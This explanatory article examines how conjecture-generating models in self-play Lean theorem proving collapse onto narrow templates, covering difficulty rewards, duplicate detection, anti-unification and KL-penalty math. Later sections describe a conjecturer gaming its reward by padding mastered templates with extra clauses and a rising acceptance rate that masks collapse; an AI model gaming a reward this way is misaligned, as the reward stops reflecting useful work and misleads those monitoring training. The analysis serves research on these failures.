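# Collapse of machine-generated conjectures into near-duplicates and narrow templates

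## Models that write their own theorems to prove

Language models can write mathematical proofs in a formal language that lets a computer check every step. A model trained to do this is called a prover. It learns by proving statements, and training uses up the supply. Some training systems therefore add a second model, the conjecturer, which invents new statements and earns a reward when they turn out to be hard but provable. These statements are called conjectures until someone knows whether they have a proof. Over a long training run, the conjecturer can settle on one pattern that earns the reward and keep producing variants of it. This narrowing onto a few patterns, topics or proof ideas is called collapse. Even if all the conjectures are correct and no two are identical, the prover may learn almost nothing from most of them.

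### What a proof assistant checks

A proof assistant is a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The two most relevant here are Lean, which Leonardo de Moura launched at Microsoft Research in 2013, and the older Isabelle. *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, the textbook from Lean's developers, distinguishes between finding a proof and verifying one. Proof assistants focus on verification, which requires every inference and calculation to be justified by earlier theorems and ultimately by a few axioms.

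A user supplies two things. The statement is a precise claim in the system's language, and the proof is the argument for it. Here is a statement from the same textbook:

`theorem and_commutative (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p`

The word after "theorem" is only a label. The brackets introduce p and q as arbitrary propositions, and the claim comes after the colon. The line means that for any propositions p and q, if p and q both hold, then q and p both hold. The proof is about as short. It assumes "p and q", takes p from the left half and q from the right half, and joins them in the opposite order to get "q and p".

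Few long proofs spell out each step like this. People and models mostly write tactics, which are commands that act on a goal. A goal is a claim still to be proved, together with the assumptions available for proving it. A tactic can finish the goal, replace it with subgoals, or fail. It constructs the detailed proof, and a small component of Lean called the kernel checks the result. According to Lean's reference manual, this check means a bug in a tactic can at worst cause a confusing error message, not an incorrect proof.

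Proofs also cite earlier theorems, which Lean's users collect in a shared library called Mathlib. The Lean community's *Mathlib statistics* page lists 220,675 theorems and 107,386 definitions in the library.

This kind of checking works even on proofs far too long for a human to read. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in roughly 17 million lines of Lean code. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that Lean's developers ran the proof through the checker and confirmed it the next day. This matters for training because every proof a model writes can be checked in the same way, easily and without a human grader.

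### Why provers run out of statements

The simplest way to train on that signal is expert iteration. The prover attempts every statement in a fixed collection, trains on those of its proofs that the proof assistant accepts, and repeats the process. *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (2022) showed that this can work without any human-written proofs for the collection, provided the statements vary enough in difficulty. The prover solves the easy ones first and uses what it learned on harder ones.

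The gains from expert iteration shrink in later rounds, however. *OptProver* (2026), which applies the method to a prover for optimization problems, reports its largest improvement in the first round and smaller ones after that. This happens because a statement the prover never proves gives it nothing to train on, and after some rounds nearly all the remaining statements are of this kind. *STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) examines a prover that had solved 11.4% of a collection of about 89,000 statements. Of its 2.5 million attempted proofs of the rest, 131 were correct, or about one in 19,000, and training on those 131 had almost no effect.

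Other forms of reinforcement learning that reward a model for each accepted proof reach the same limit. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trained a prover on 3,323 statements. Its best method without a conjecturer left 1,346 of them unsolved after about four million attempts.

Programs that learn games such as chess by playing themselves have an easier task than provers, because their opponent is always about as strong as they are. A prover has only a set of statements, and *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* points out that when a statement is too hard, nothing in the setup produces an easier one to try first. The paper concluded that continued improvement might reduce to generating suitable statements.

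One way to get more statements is to translate them from ordinary mathematical writing. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof trained on 80 million automatically translated statements, according to Nature Asia. Yet even a collection this large limits what a model can learn. Dong and Ma argue that a model is unlikely to pick up college-level proof techniques from high-school problems alone, however long it practises. The other way is to have a model write statements at whatever difficulty the prover needs next.

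### One round of self-play

Self-play here means training in which a conjecturer and a prover each supply training signal to the other. They can be two models or one model in two roles. Examples are Dong and Ma's STP, Bailey and colleagues' SGS, and Minimo, which Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024) train from bare axioms in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*. Details differ, but a typical round has four steps.

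1. The conjecturer writes a batch of statements. Often its prompt contains an existing theorem, and its task is to write something related.
2. The prover makes K separate attempts at each conjecture. The attempts differ because the model samples its output at random. Dong and Ma use K = 32, and Bailey and colleagues use K = 8.
3. The proof assistant accepts or rejects every attempt.
4. Both models update. The prover trains on accepted proofs, usually leaving out those of easy statements. The conjecturer trains to write more conjectures like the ones that earned a high reward.

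Generated conjectures give the prover a much denser training signal. In Dong and Ma's training, the prover proved at least 47% of the conjectures at a stage when its attempts on the remaining human-written problems almost always failed.

What the conjecturer learns depends on the reward in step 4, and that reward usually starts from the pass rate, the share of attempts that the proof assistant accepts. (Some papers call it the solve rate.) For a conjecture c,

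s(c) = (accepted attempts at c) / K.

A difficulty reward is high when the pass rate is low but above zero. *CompassPlay* (2026), a more recent self-play method, gives the common form:

r(c) = 1 − s(c) if s(c) > 0, and r(c) = 0 if s(c) = 0.

When K = 8, a conjecture with no accepted proof has a pass rate of 0/8 and earns 0, since the prover has nothing to learn from it. With one accepted proof, the pass rate is 1/8 and the reward is 7/8, the most any conjecture can earn. With eight, the reward is 1 − 1 = 0 again because the conjecture was too easy. Actual systems adjust these cutoffs. Bailey and colleagues also give nothing to the easiest 30% of each batch, while Dong and Ma keep only conjectures with pass rates above 0 and at most 1/4.

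Eight attempts give only a noisy estimate of the prover's success rate. If the prover's true chance of proving a conjecture is 1/8 per attempt, all eight attempts will fail about 34% of the time, and the conjecture will get no reward even though it is just what the reward is meant to favour. The average reward for a conjecture with true chance p is (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸, which is largest when p is about 0.26. So in practice the formula favours statements that the prover gets right about one time in four, which are somewhat easier than the 1/8 in the worked example would suggest.

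### What the difficulty reward leaves out

This formula depends only on how often the prover succeeds on a conjecture. It has no term for the other conjectures in the batch or for those from earlier rounds.

The statements 1 + 0 = 1, 2 + 0 = 2, 3 + 0 = 3 and so on all come from one template, n + 0 = n, where n is a blank to be filled with a number. Every one is well formed and true, and no two have exactly the same text, so a program that rejects only exact repeats would accept them all. Because there are infinitely many numbers, a conjecturer could keep producing these statements forever without writing anything invalid or repeating itself.

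Mathematically, the family counts as at most one statement, because the general theorem, n + 0 = n for every natural number n, already covers cases such as 4,817 + 0 = 4,817. Lean proves each case with the tactic `rfl`, which closes an equation when both sides compute to the same thing. Lecture slides from a VIASM (2026) mini-course in Hanoi note that `rfl` also proves the general theorem. The mirror image, 0 + n = n, needs a proof by induction.

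This family isolates the question of novelty. It would earn the conjecturer no difficulty reward, because any competent prover would score 8/8 on every member. The problem arises when the prover finds a template's instances hard. If each instance has a pass rate of 1/8, one hundred instances earn 100 × 7/8 = 87.5 in total, the same as one hundred theorems with that pass rate that each come from a different area of mathematics. *CompassPlay* objects more generally that tasks with equal solve rates get equal scores, even if they exercise different skills and differ in what they would teach.

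A template can produce theorems that are hard to prove but not mathematically deep. Chen and Li (2026) observe in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* that the set of theorems a prover can prove may grow large but consist of many related, non-fundamental ones, such as increasingly complicated arithmetic problems. The proof assistant doesn't help with this, because the rules of mathematics determine whether a proof is correct but, as Poesia and colleagues stress, not which statements are worth proving.

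### False and mistranslated statements

Two other faults are easy to confuse with collapse, and both have their own remedies.

A false conjecture has no proof, so its pass rate is zero and it earns no reward. False conjectures waste the prover's attempts, but a difficulty reward gives the conjecturer no reason to write them. A true conjecture that the prover can't prove also has a pass rate of zero, so the pass rate alone can't distinguish it from a false one.

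A mistranslation is a formal statement that fails to express the textbook or competition sentence it was meant to express. The kernel checks the proof against the formal statement, but *SemantEq* (2026) notes that it does not check whether that statement matches the informal problem. *Sage* (2026), a system for translating mathematics into Lean, lists typical errors that still compile, including dropped hypotheses, altered bounds and empty placeholders. For example, dropping "greater than 2" from "every prime greater than 2 is odd" makes the statement false, while changing the 2 to a 10 produces a different theorem that is true and provable. *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) singles out errors of the second kind as the hardest to notice, because the statement passes the usual checks of whether it compiles and whether a prover can prove it. The experts who examined the Riemann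 hypothesis proof faced the same issue, and the Slovak news agency TASR reported that they confirmed both that the Lean code stated the hypothesis correctly and that the proof was valid (*Experti potvrdili dôkaz Riemannovej hypotézy matematika L. Alpögeho*, 2026).

A small hand check by Dong and Ma shows that a statement can be translated accurately and still be unprovable. They drew 20 statements at random from those their prover had not solved. Sixteen were accurate translations, but only seven of the 20 were provable. At least nine were therefore accurate translations of statements that cannot be proved as written, for instance because the original left out an assumption. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that some of the statements provers fail to prove are impossible rather than hard. Bailey and colleagues tried to remove unprovable statements before training. They started with 5,000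 translated problems and dropped those that a language model, GPT-5 mini, judged unprovable because of a translation error, which left the 3,323 mentioned above.

When a model makes up a conjecture, there is no source sentence it could misrepresent, and if a proof assistant accepts a proof of the conjecture, the conjecture is true. A thousand conjectures built from one template can meet both conditions. To detect the repetition, one has to compare the conjectures with each other, which requires a definition of when two conjectures are the same.

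## When two conjectures count as the same

Several definitions of sameness are in use, and they give different answers. The table below sets out seven, roughly from strictest to loosest. Each row compares some other statement with the same theorem about real numbers:

`theorem base (x y : ℝ) : 2 * x * y ≤ x^2 + y^2`

It holds because x² + y² − 2xy equals (x − y)², and a square is never negative.

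| Relation | It holds between two statements when | Example of a partner for `base` |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | they match character for character, apart from the label | `(x y : ℝ) : 2 * x * y ≤ x^2 + y^2` |
| Renamed variables | renaming variables turns one into the other | `(a b : ℝ) : 2 * a * b ≤ a^2 + b^2` |
| Same after simplification | a fixed set of simplifying rules turns both into the same text | `(x y : ℝ) : 2 * x * y + 0 ≤ x^2 + y^2` |
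| Short proof each way | a prover that may cite either one can prove the other within a fixed limit | `(x y : ℝ) : 0 ≤ (x - y)^2` |
| Instance (subsumption) | filling in variables of one gives the other | `(x : ℝ) : 2 * x * 3 ≤ x^2 + 3^2` |
| Same proof idea | the same argument proves both | `(x y z : ℝ) : x*y + y*z + z*x ≤ x^2 + y^2 + z^2` |
| Same template | filling the holes of one pattern gives both | `(x y : ℝ) : 2 * x * y ≤ x^3 + y^3` |

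The order is only rough, because the relations differ in kind. Subsumption has a direction, because setting y = 3 in `base` gives its partner, but no value of the partner's single variable gives back `base`. "Same proof idea" has no exact definition. In the example, both proofs write the difference between the two sides as a sum of squares, and a reader has to judge whether they share one idea. Sharing a template doesn't require both statements to be true. The partner in the last row is false, since x = y = −1 gives 2 ≤ −2.

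Checking whether two conjectures differ only in their variable names requires no proof search. In *The Equational Theories Project*, Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025) counted two equations about a single operation, ◇, as the same if renaming variables, swapping the two sides, or both turned one into the other. They kept one equation from each group, so (x ◇ y) ◇ z = y was replaced by x = (y ◇ x) ◇ z. This left 4,694 equations that use the operation at most four times.

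Simplifying statements before comparing them catches more duplicates, but the result depends on the rules used. Lean has a built-in test, definitional equality, which it checks by computing and unfolding definitions. By this test 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 = 2 are the same statement, but *SemantEq* notes that swapping x and y in x + y = z produces a different one. Adding more rules can make distinct statements look the same, because rules strong enough to prove a statement reduce it to `True`.

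### Why logical equivalence fails

Mathematicians usually call two statements equivalent if each implies the other. This works badly for theorems, because any two proved statements are equivalent in this sense. To show that P implies Q, one can assume P, ignore it and give the proof of Q, and the converse works the same way. *SemantEq* gives the example of "5 is prime" and "the square root of 2 is irrational", which are equivalent in Lean by this definition.

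In self-play, every conjecture that earns a difficulty reward has a proof, so all of them are equivalent to each other, whatever they are about. A filter that kept one statement from each equivalence class would keep only one of them.

Logical equivalence is more informative about statements that hold in some settings and fail in others. The law x ◇ y = y ◇ x holds if ◇ is addition and fails if it is subtraction. Bolan and colleagues determined, for every pair of their 4,694 laws, whether every operation that satisfies one law also satisfies the other. Grouping laws that imply each other gave 1,415 classes. The largest contains 1,496 laws, all equivalent to x = y, which holds only if there is at most one element to operate on.

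Even here, a filter that treats equivalent laws as duplicates can discard a discovery. It would remove the law x = (y ◇ x) ◇ ((x ◇ z) ◇ z), which is in that largest class, as a copy of x = y. But their equivalence is a hard theorem, and every known proof of it was originally found with computer assistance. Such a filter also could not work in general, because no algorithm can decide every implication between laws of this kind.

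### Duplicates relative to a prover and a budget

The usual remedy is to limit how much work the prover may do. For a fixed prover and a budget b, measured for instance in proof steps, conjecture A yields conjecture B if the prover, allowed to cite A, proves B within b. Two conjectures are duplicates if each yields the other.

This still fails for easy theorems. As *AIProver* (2026) observes, anything implies a theorem that automation can prove by itself, so a special case of an easy theorem passes as equivalent to it. For instance, a prover given 4,817 + 0 = 4,817 can ignore it and prove n + 0 = n with `rfl`. A control run detects this by having the prover try again without A. If it still proves B, the first success doesn't count. The automatic search in *SemantEq* includes such a check.

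Whether two conjectures count as the same depends on the budget. Suppose proving B from A takes 5 steps and proving A from B takes 8, while proving A from scratch takes 90 steps and proving B from scratch takes 100.

- With a budget of 6, the prover gets from A to B but not back, so the two are not duplicates.
- With a budget of 50, it gets both ways, and both control runs fail. The two are duplicates.
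- With a budget of 200, it proves both from scratch. Without the control they are duplicates of each other and of every other theorem the prover can reach. With the control they are not duplicates at all.

Whether two conjectures count as duplicates therefore depends on the prover and the budget. In self-play the prover also improves, which lowers all four step counts, so the same pair can change status between rounds under the same budget. The order in which conjectures arrive can matter too. If A and B are 8 steps apart, and so are B and C, then A and C may be 16 steps apart. With a budget of 10, B duplicates both A and C, but A and C don't duplicate each other, so what a filter keeps can depend on which conjecture arrives first.

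In real tests too, the notion of equivalence depends on the permitted tactics, as *ProofBridge* (2025) concludes. Most of these tests come from work on translating textbook mathematics into Lean, where they compare a new translation with a trusted one. *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking* (Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) gives two versions of such a test. The narrower one uses a single search tactic, `exact?`, and lets it cite only the other statement. It recognised 30.9% of the translations that people had marked as correct. Allowing a few more proof strategies raised this to 48.3% on the same pairs.

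A stronger prover alone does not make the test better. *SemantEq* asked the language model GPT-5.6 Sol to prove both directions for 104 pairs that human reviewers had judged non-equivalent. When the instructions allowed any valid proof, the model succeeded on 43 pairs under one prompt and 45 under another. The broader test from Poiroux and colleagues has the same weakness. It accepted 54 of a separate set of 100 non-equivalent pairs chosen to expose such errors, including 13 of the 14 that matched a statement with an unrelated true fact.

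The paper's own solution limits the kinds of steps a proof may use rather than their number. A proof may rearrange a statement's logical parts, rewrite it with equations or "if and only if" theorems from the library, change or fill in variables, and weaken the claim in a few simple ways. It may not prove the target independently. A program that searches for such proofs accepted none of the 100 misleading pairs.

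Whether two statements count as the same still depends on the program's search limit and on the library it uses. In an example from a 1996 olympiad problem, one statement multiplies a sum of 90 terms by 1/90 and the other divides each term by 90. Two library equations turn one into the other. The program matches them when it is allowed to chain two rewrites, but its default limit is one, so by default it does not count them as the same. The allowed rewrites come from Mathlib, so a new theorem there can make two old statements count as the same.

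### What a template is, exactly

A template is a statement with holes. The template of a set of statements can be defined precisely, using a concept from logic, as their least general generalisation. A pattern is a common generalisation of the statements if filling its holes in different ways gives each of them. It is the least general one if every other common generalisation can be turned into it by filling holes, which means it keeps everything the statements have in common.

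Computing the least general generalisation of two expressions is called anti-unification. Cerna and Kutsia (2023), in *Anti-unification and Generalization*, trace the idea to Gordon Plotkin and John Reynolds, who introduced it independently in 1970. For the basic version, in which holes stand for whole expressions, they report that a least general generalisation always exists and is unique apart from the names of the holes. Plotkin's algorithm compares two expressions from the outside in. If their symbols match, it keeps the symbol and moves on to the parts; otherwise it puts in a hole, using the same hole each time the same mismatch occurs. *Proof-Carrying Parameters in Certified Symbolic Execution* (2021) presents the algorithm as one rule applied repeatedly.

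Take the statements 2 + 3 = 3 + 2 and 5 + 7 = 7 + 5.

1. Both are equations, so the template keeps the equals sign.
2. Both left sides are sums, so it keeps the plus sign. Inside, 2 against 5 becomes the hole x, and 3 against 7 becomes y.
3. Both right sides are sums too. Here 3 against 7 has come up before, so it becomes y again, and 2 against 5 becomes x again.

The template is x + y = y + x, the commutative law. Without the rule that a repeated mismatch gets the same variable, the template would have been x + y = z + w, which also covers both statements but doesn't express commutativity.

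The list of laws from Bolan and colleagues shows how much information is lost when laws are compared only by shape. They define the shape of a law as what remains when one symbol replaces every variable, so a shape doesn't record which variables repeat. The associative law, x ◇ (y ◇ z) = (x ◇ y) ◇ z, has six places for variables. Variables can repeat across six places in 203 different patterns, so the law shares its shape with 202 others, including x ◇ (y ◇ z) = (y ◇ z) ◇ x, which means something quite different.

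True statements can share a false template. For example, 2 + 2 = 2 × 2 and 0 + 0 = 0 × 0 share the template x + x = x × x, which fails for x = 1. Sharing a template is therefore different from being subsumed by a theorem. A proof of the general statement makes every instance redundant, but if the template is false or unproved, each true instance still needs its own proof.

Plotkin also extended subsumption to statements with hypotheses. The definition treats "if P then Q" as a set with two members, "not P" and "Q". One statement subsumes another if filling in its variables turns its set into a subset of the other's. An extra hypothesis R adds a third member, "not R", so "if P then Q" subsumes "if P and R then Q". A conjecturer that copies `base` and adds the assumption x > 0 therefore produces a weaker version of a theorem it already had.

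Any two statements share some template, because a single hole generalises any two expressions. For 2 + 3 = 3 + 2 and 4 × 6 = 6 × 4, the algorithm gives u = v, which covers every equation. Allowing a hole to stand for an operation gives the more useful x ∘ y = y ∘ x, but the least general pattern is then not guaranteed to be unique. Cerna and Kutsia report that with unrestricted holes for functions it may not exist at all, because one can always find a more specific pattern. Restricted versions avoid this.

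The algorithm also compares symbols rather than meanings. If it is allowed to reorder sums, a + a + b and b + b + a have two best templates, x + x + y and x + a + b, neither more general than the other. Anyone who counts templates therefore has to specify which holes and rewrites are allowed, and how much of each statement the template must fix.

### Four test cases

The following cases show how the relations differ. The table omits the rows for statements that are identical as text, after renaming, or after simplification, because none of the cases meets those conditions.

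| Relation | Unions of three kinds of set | Geometric series | Powers of 1 + x | Union and intersection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short proof each way, using the other statement | no | yes | yes, except for n = 1 | no |
| One an instance of the other | no | yes, after some arithmetic | no | no |
| Same proof idea | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Same template | yes | only after rewriting | yes | yes |

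The unions come from Onda, Kasaura and colleagues (2025), in *LeanConjecturer*, a system that generates variations on theorems in Mathlib. In topology, the interior of a set is the largest open set inside it, and the closure is the smallest closed set that contains it. The system worked with three weakened versions of "open":

- A is semi-open if A ⊆ closure (interior A).
- A is alpha-open if A ⊆ interior (closure (interior A)).
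- A is pre-open if A ⊆ interior (closure A).

Among the results Onda and colleagues list as notable are that the union of two semi-open sets is semi-open, and the same for alpha-open and pre-open sets. The Lean statements differ only in the defined property:

`theorem semi_open_union (hA : SemiOpen A) (hB : SemiOpen B) : SemiOpen (A ∪ B)`

The three proofs are nearly the same too. Each takes a point of the union, splits into the cases where it lies in A or in B, and uses the fact that enlarging a set can only enlarge its interior and closure.

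Still, none of the three theorems is an instance of another, and none on its own helps to prove another, so a pairwise test with a control run would keep all three. But the alpha-open theorem follows immediately from the other two together, because a set is alpha-open exactly when it is both semi-open and pre-open.

Their template, with a hole Q for the property, is "if A and B have Q, then A ∪ B has Q". This is false in general, because two sets with exactly one element each can have a union with two. Unfolding the definitions gives a better pattern, in which each property has the form A ⊆ F(A), where F is some combination of interior and closure. If F is monotone, meaning that a larger set gives a larger result, then A ⊆ F(A) ⊆ F(A ∪ B), and the same holds for B, so A ∪ B ⊆ F(A ∪ B). This theorem covers all three cases and others, such as sets with A ⊆ closure (interior (closure A)).

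Generalising is progress here because someone has to notice that the condition that matters is monotonicity, which none of the three statements mentions. The generated library also contains a different generalisation, that the union of any collection of semi-open sets is semi-open. It includes the two-set theorem as a special case, but applying the two-set theorem repeatedly only covers finite collections.

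The geometric series is one of the conjectures that Dong and Ma selected to illustrate the output of STP. The prompt contained this theorem, the seed, in which ∑' denotes an infinite sum:

`∑' k : ℕ, (1/4)^k * (Real.sqrt 5 / 4) = Real.sqrt 5 / 3`

The conjecturer replaced the constant with a variable:

`(a : ℝ) (ha : 0 < a ∧ a ≤ 1) : ∑' i : ℕ, 1 / 4^i * a = a / (1 - 1/4)`

Setting a = √5/4 gives the seed after some arithmetic. A purely syntactic comparison would miss this because the two statements write the powers and the right-hand side differently. Their template is only "the sum of F(k) × y equals z / w", which does not show a geometric series.

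This generalisation is close to repetition. Multiplying every term of the seed by 4a/√5 changes its sum from √5/3 to 4a/3, which equals a / (1 − 1/4), so the general case follows from the special one in a single step. The assumption 0 < a ≤ 1 is unnecessary. The variable makes the theorem easier to reuse but adds almost nothing to prove. Replacing the ratio 1/4 with any r between −1 and 1 would be a larger step, since rescaling the terms of this series cannot change its ratio. A reasonable rule is that a generalisation is progress if there is a short proof of the special statement from the general one, but no short proof of the general statement from the special one. Under that rule, whether a generalisation is progress also depends on the prover and its budget.

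In another of Dong and Ma's examples, the seed is 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² for x between 0 and 1, and the conjecture is (1 + x)^(2n) ≥ 1 + x^n for the same x and every whole number n ≥ 1. The seed is not a special case of the conjecture, although it looks like one. Setting n = 1 gives (1 + x)² ≥ 1 + x, and getting from there to the seed also requires x² ≤ x. In the other direction, the seed gives the conjecture for n ≥ 2, because then (1 + x)^(2n) ≥ (1 + x)² ≥ 1 + x² ≥ 1 + x^n, but the case n = 1 needs a separate argument.

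Anti-unification is more revealing here. Written with the smaller side first, the two statements have the template 1 + x^p ≤ (1 + x)^q. For x between 0 and 1 this is a theorem whenever p and q are at least 1, and the proof is one line:

1 + x^p ≤ 1 + x ≤ (1 + x)^q

Both statements are therefore instances of the template, which is easier to prove than the conjecture looks. Dong and Ma describe the conjecture as harder than its seed but provable by similar techniques, which seems fair. The seed reduces to 0 ≤ 2x, while the conjecture needs a fact about all powers.

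Introducing n is therefore some progress, but the resulting inequality is very loose. For x = 1 and n = 5 it gives 1,024 ≥ 2. A sharper generalisation would be (1 + x)^n ≥ 1 + x^n for all x ≥ 0, which contains the seed as its case n = 2 and implies the conjecture. If the conjecturer instead continued with (1 + x)^(3n) ≥ 1 + x^n and (1 + x)^(4n) ≥ 1 + x^n, these would be repetitions, because 1 + x is at least 1 and so each follows immediately from the one before.

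For the last case, take the theorem about semi-open sets and change one symbol, from union to intersection:

`theorem semi_open_inter (hA : SemiOpen A) (hB : SemiOpen B) : SemiOpen (A ∩ B)`

This is false. On the real line, the intervals [0, 1] and [1, 2] are both semi-open, but their intersection is the single point 1, which is not semi-open because its interior is empty. Measures of text similarity would rate the two statements as almost identical, and the statements share a template once the operation is left blank. But they are not equivalent even in the plain logical sense, since one is true and the other is false.

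The same change also makes the pre-open version false, because the rational numbers are pre-open, and so are the irrational numbers together with 0, but their intersection is {0}, which is not pre-open. The alpha-open version stays true, but its proof needs more than monotonicity. It also uses the fact that, for open sets U and V, any point in the interior of both closures is in the interior of the closure of U ∩ V. Intersections therefore distinguish the alpha-open theorem from the other two, although all three were hard to tell apart for unions.

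## Why rewarding each conjecture separately favours one template

Nobody has to intend a collapse for it to happen. The usual training objective scores each conjecture separately, and *CompassPlay* writes it as the expected reward of a single conjecture drawn from the conjecturer. If π(c) is the probability that the conjecturer writes c, and r(c) is the reward for c, training looks for the distribution π that maximises

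J(π) = Σ π(c) · r(c),

where the sum runs over all conjectures. This expression is linear in π, so a half-and-half mixture of two distributions scores exactly the average of their two scores. Mixing never earns anything extra.

Suppose conjectures from template A earn an average reward of 0.6 and those from template B earn 0.5. A conjecturer that splits its output evenly averages 0.55, and one that writes only A averages 0.6. Writing more of A and less of B always raises the average, however small the gap between them. The average is therefore highest when the model writes only the highest-reward statements, and always writing the same one of these does just as well as varying them. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) gives a short proof of this for a model choosing its next word, and the same algebra applies to whole statements.

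If several statements tie for the best reward, every way of dividing the probability among them is optimal, so the objective allows variety but does not favour it. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) point out in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that a model rewarded for correct answers scores the same whether it gives one correct answer every time or gives all the correct answers equally often.

When the prompt contains an existing theorem, the argument applies to each prompt separately, and the best conjecture can differ between prompts. This keeps some variety of subject, but the conjecturer can still learn one modification, such as raising an exponent, and apply it to every theorem it receives.

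### A penalty for leaving the starting model

Most training methods also penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. The penalty is a constant β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π(c)/start(c)) over the conjectures c that the current model writes. Here π(c) and start(c) are the probabilities that the current and starting models give to c.

At the best distribution, moving a little probability from one conjecture to another cannot help. The quantity r(c) − β·log(π(c)/start(c)) must therefore be the same for every c that the starting model can write. Solving for π gives

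π(c) ∝ start(c) · exp(r(c)/β).

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the formula in full with a Lagrange multiplier. Under this formula, training multiplies the odds of the higher-reward conjecture over a lower-reward one by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between their rewards. With a gap of 0.5 and β = 0.1, the factor is exp(5), or about 148. If the two conjectures start out equally likely, they end up at 99.3% and 0.7%. If the higher-reward one starts at 1%, it still ends up at 60%.

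The result depends heavily on β. The same gap multiplies the odds by only 1.6 when β = 1, but by about 5 × 10²¹ when β = 0.01. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) conclude in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that, with the weak penalties in common use, even the optimal policy tends to concentrate its probability in one place. If so, a collapsed model may have optimised its objective correctly.

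Conjectures with equal rewards keep their initial odds relative to each other, and GX-Chen and colleagues stress that changing β does not alter this. If every instance of a template earns the same reward, training does not change the variety within that template, but it multiplies the template's odds against one with a lower reward by 148. At the optimum, the model can produce thousands of different statements, nearly all from one template.

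A larger β keeps more of the original variety, but its effect on how many problems the model solves depends on the task. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) compared a strong penalty (β = 0.3) with a method that retrains on correct solutions found earlier. On PantryPlan, where the starting model was already varied, the penalty gave a diversity score of 0.93, against 0.56 for retraining, and slightly more problems were solved within eight attempts. On MathIR, diversity was also higher with the penalty, at 0.10 against 0.04, but the share of problems solved fell from 82% to 21%.

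The formula also assumes that the model can represent the ideal distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a model that can't and is rewarded only for valid outputs. When β is small, a model that always gives one valid output can score higher than a varied one that sometimes makes mistakes, so training tends towards few outputs even if the ideal distribution is broad. This prediction is qualitative, but a conjecturer is in a similar position because it cannot cover all of mathematics while writing only provable statements.

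### Repeated training on accepted conjectures

Some systems have no explicit penalty. They sample conjectures, keep those that meet the reward criterion, train on them and repeat. Let p(k) be the share of conjectures that come from template k, and a(k) the template's acceptance rate, meaning the fraction of its conjectures that the system keeps. If the model learns to reproduce exactly the mix it trains on, then

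p_next(k) ∝ p(k) · a(k).

Take three templates with starting shares of 20%, 40% and 40% and acceptance rates of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

| Rounds completed | Template 1 | Template 2 | Template 3 | Conjectures accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 40% | 40% | 18% |
| 1 | 33% | 44% | 22% | 21% |
| 2 | 47% | 42% | 11% | 24% |
| 5 | 79% | 21% | 0.6% | 28% |
| 10 | 97% | 3% | 0.003% | 30% |

The first template starts as the rarest and ends up accounting for nearly all conjectures. Meanwhile, the share of conjectures that are accepted rises from 18% to 30%, so anyone who watches only that number will see steady improvement.

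After t rounds, the share of template k is proportional to start(k)·a(k)^t, which equals start(k)·exp(t·log a(k)). This is the penalty formula with log a(k) as the reward and β = 1/t, so each further round has the same effect as weakening the penalty. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) prove this correspondence in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* for image generators that retrain on the pictures users pick, in the limit where users choose from very many candidates. They also prove that the process converges to the highest-reward outputs the first model could produce.

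Ferbach and colleagues prove that mixing original data into the training data keeps the distribution within a bounded distance of the reference. In the three-template example, if half of each round's training data comes from the original 20/40/40 mix, the shares settle at about 35%, 38% and 26%.

This idealised example assumes that acceptance rates stay fixed, that no new templates appear and that training on one template does not affect the others. None of these assumptions holds exactly for a neural network. The fixed acceptance rates are the most doubtful, because in self-play the prover learns from the same conjectures. A designer can also change the mix of conjectures before training, as Dong and Ma do by reweighting the accepted ones.

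### Mastered templates and adjustable ones

A difficulty reward might seem to correct itself. As the prover practises a template, its pass rate s rises and the reward 1 − s falls towards zero, so the conjecturer has to find something else.

Bailey and colleagues tried a conjecturer that they never trained, and fewer of its conjectures remained useful for training the prover as the prover mastered them. A difficulty reward can discourage the crudest copying. In the Lean runs of *CompassPlay*, the conjecturer's prompts contained theorems that the prover had already proved, so a copy of one would usually be too easy to earn much reward. Under the difficulty reward, near-copies of the prompt fell below 1% of the conjectures eligible for reward by iteration 40. However, that measure compares each conjecture only with its own prompt, so it would not detect conjectures that resemble each other.

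Variety may not return even if every template eventually stops being rewarded. Suppose that after five rounds of the three-template example, the prover masters template 1 and the template's acceptance rate drops from 0.3 to 0.05. Three rounds later, the conjecturer has mostly switched to template 2, which has a 94% share, while template 1 is down to 6% and template 3 is still below 1%.

Losing reward also does not always lead the conjecturer to try new kinds of conjecture. In Bailey and colleagues' experiments, the prover became almost deterministic with one training method, and proved most conjectures either every time or never. Conjectures of both kinds earn zero reward, so the conjecturer stopped learning.

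A more serious problem for the objection is that some templates have adjustable difficulty. The conjecturer can make a mastered template hard again without changing its idea by adding a clause, raising an exponent or lengthening an expression.

Suppose a template joins several simple claims with "and", and the prover proves each claim with probability 0.9, independently of the others. With 13 claims, the pass rate is 0.9¹³, or about 25%, which is close to the pass rate at which the reward based on eight attempts is highest on average. Practice then raises the prover's chance on each claim to 0.99. The 13-claim version now has a pass rate of 88% and earns little. But a version with 134 claims, about ten times as long, has a pass rate of 26% and earns about as much as the old one did, even though the prover almost always proves each individual claim.

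Selection favours such templates over time because their reward lasts, even if they start with the lowest reward. In the example above, template 3 had fallen to 0.6% of the output after five rounds. Suppose the prover then masters the first two templates, so that their acceptance rates drop to 0.01, while template 3 is adjustable and stays at 0.1. The odds of template 3 against the other two then grow tenfold each round, and after three more rounds it makes up 87% of the output.

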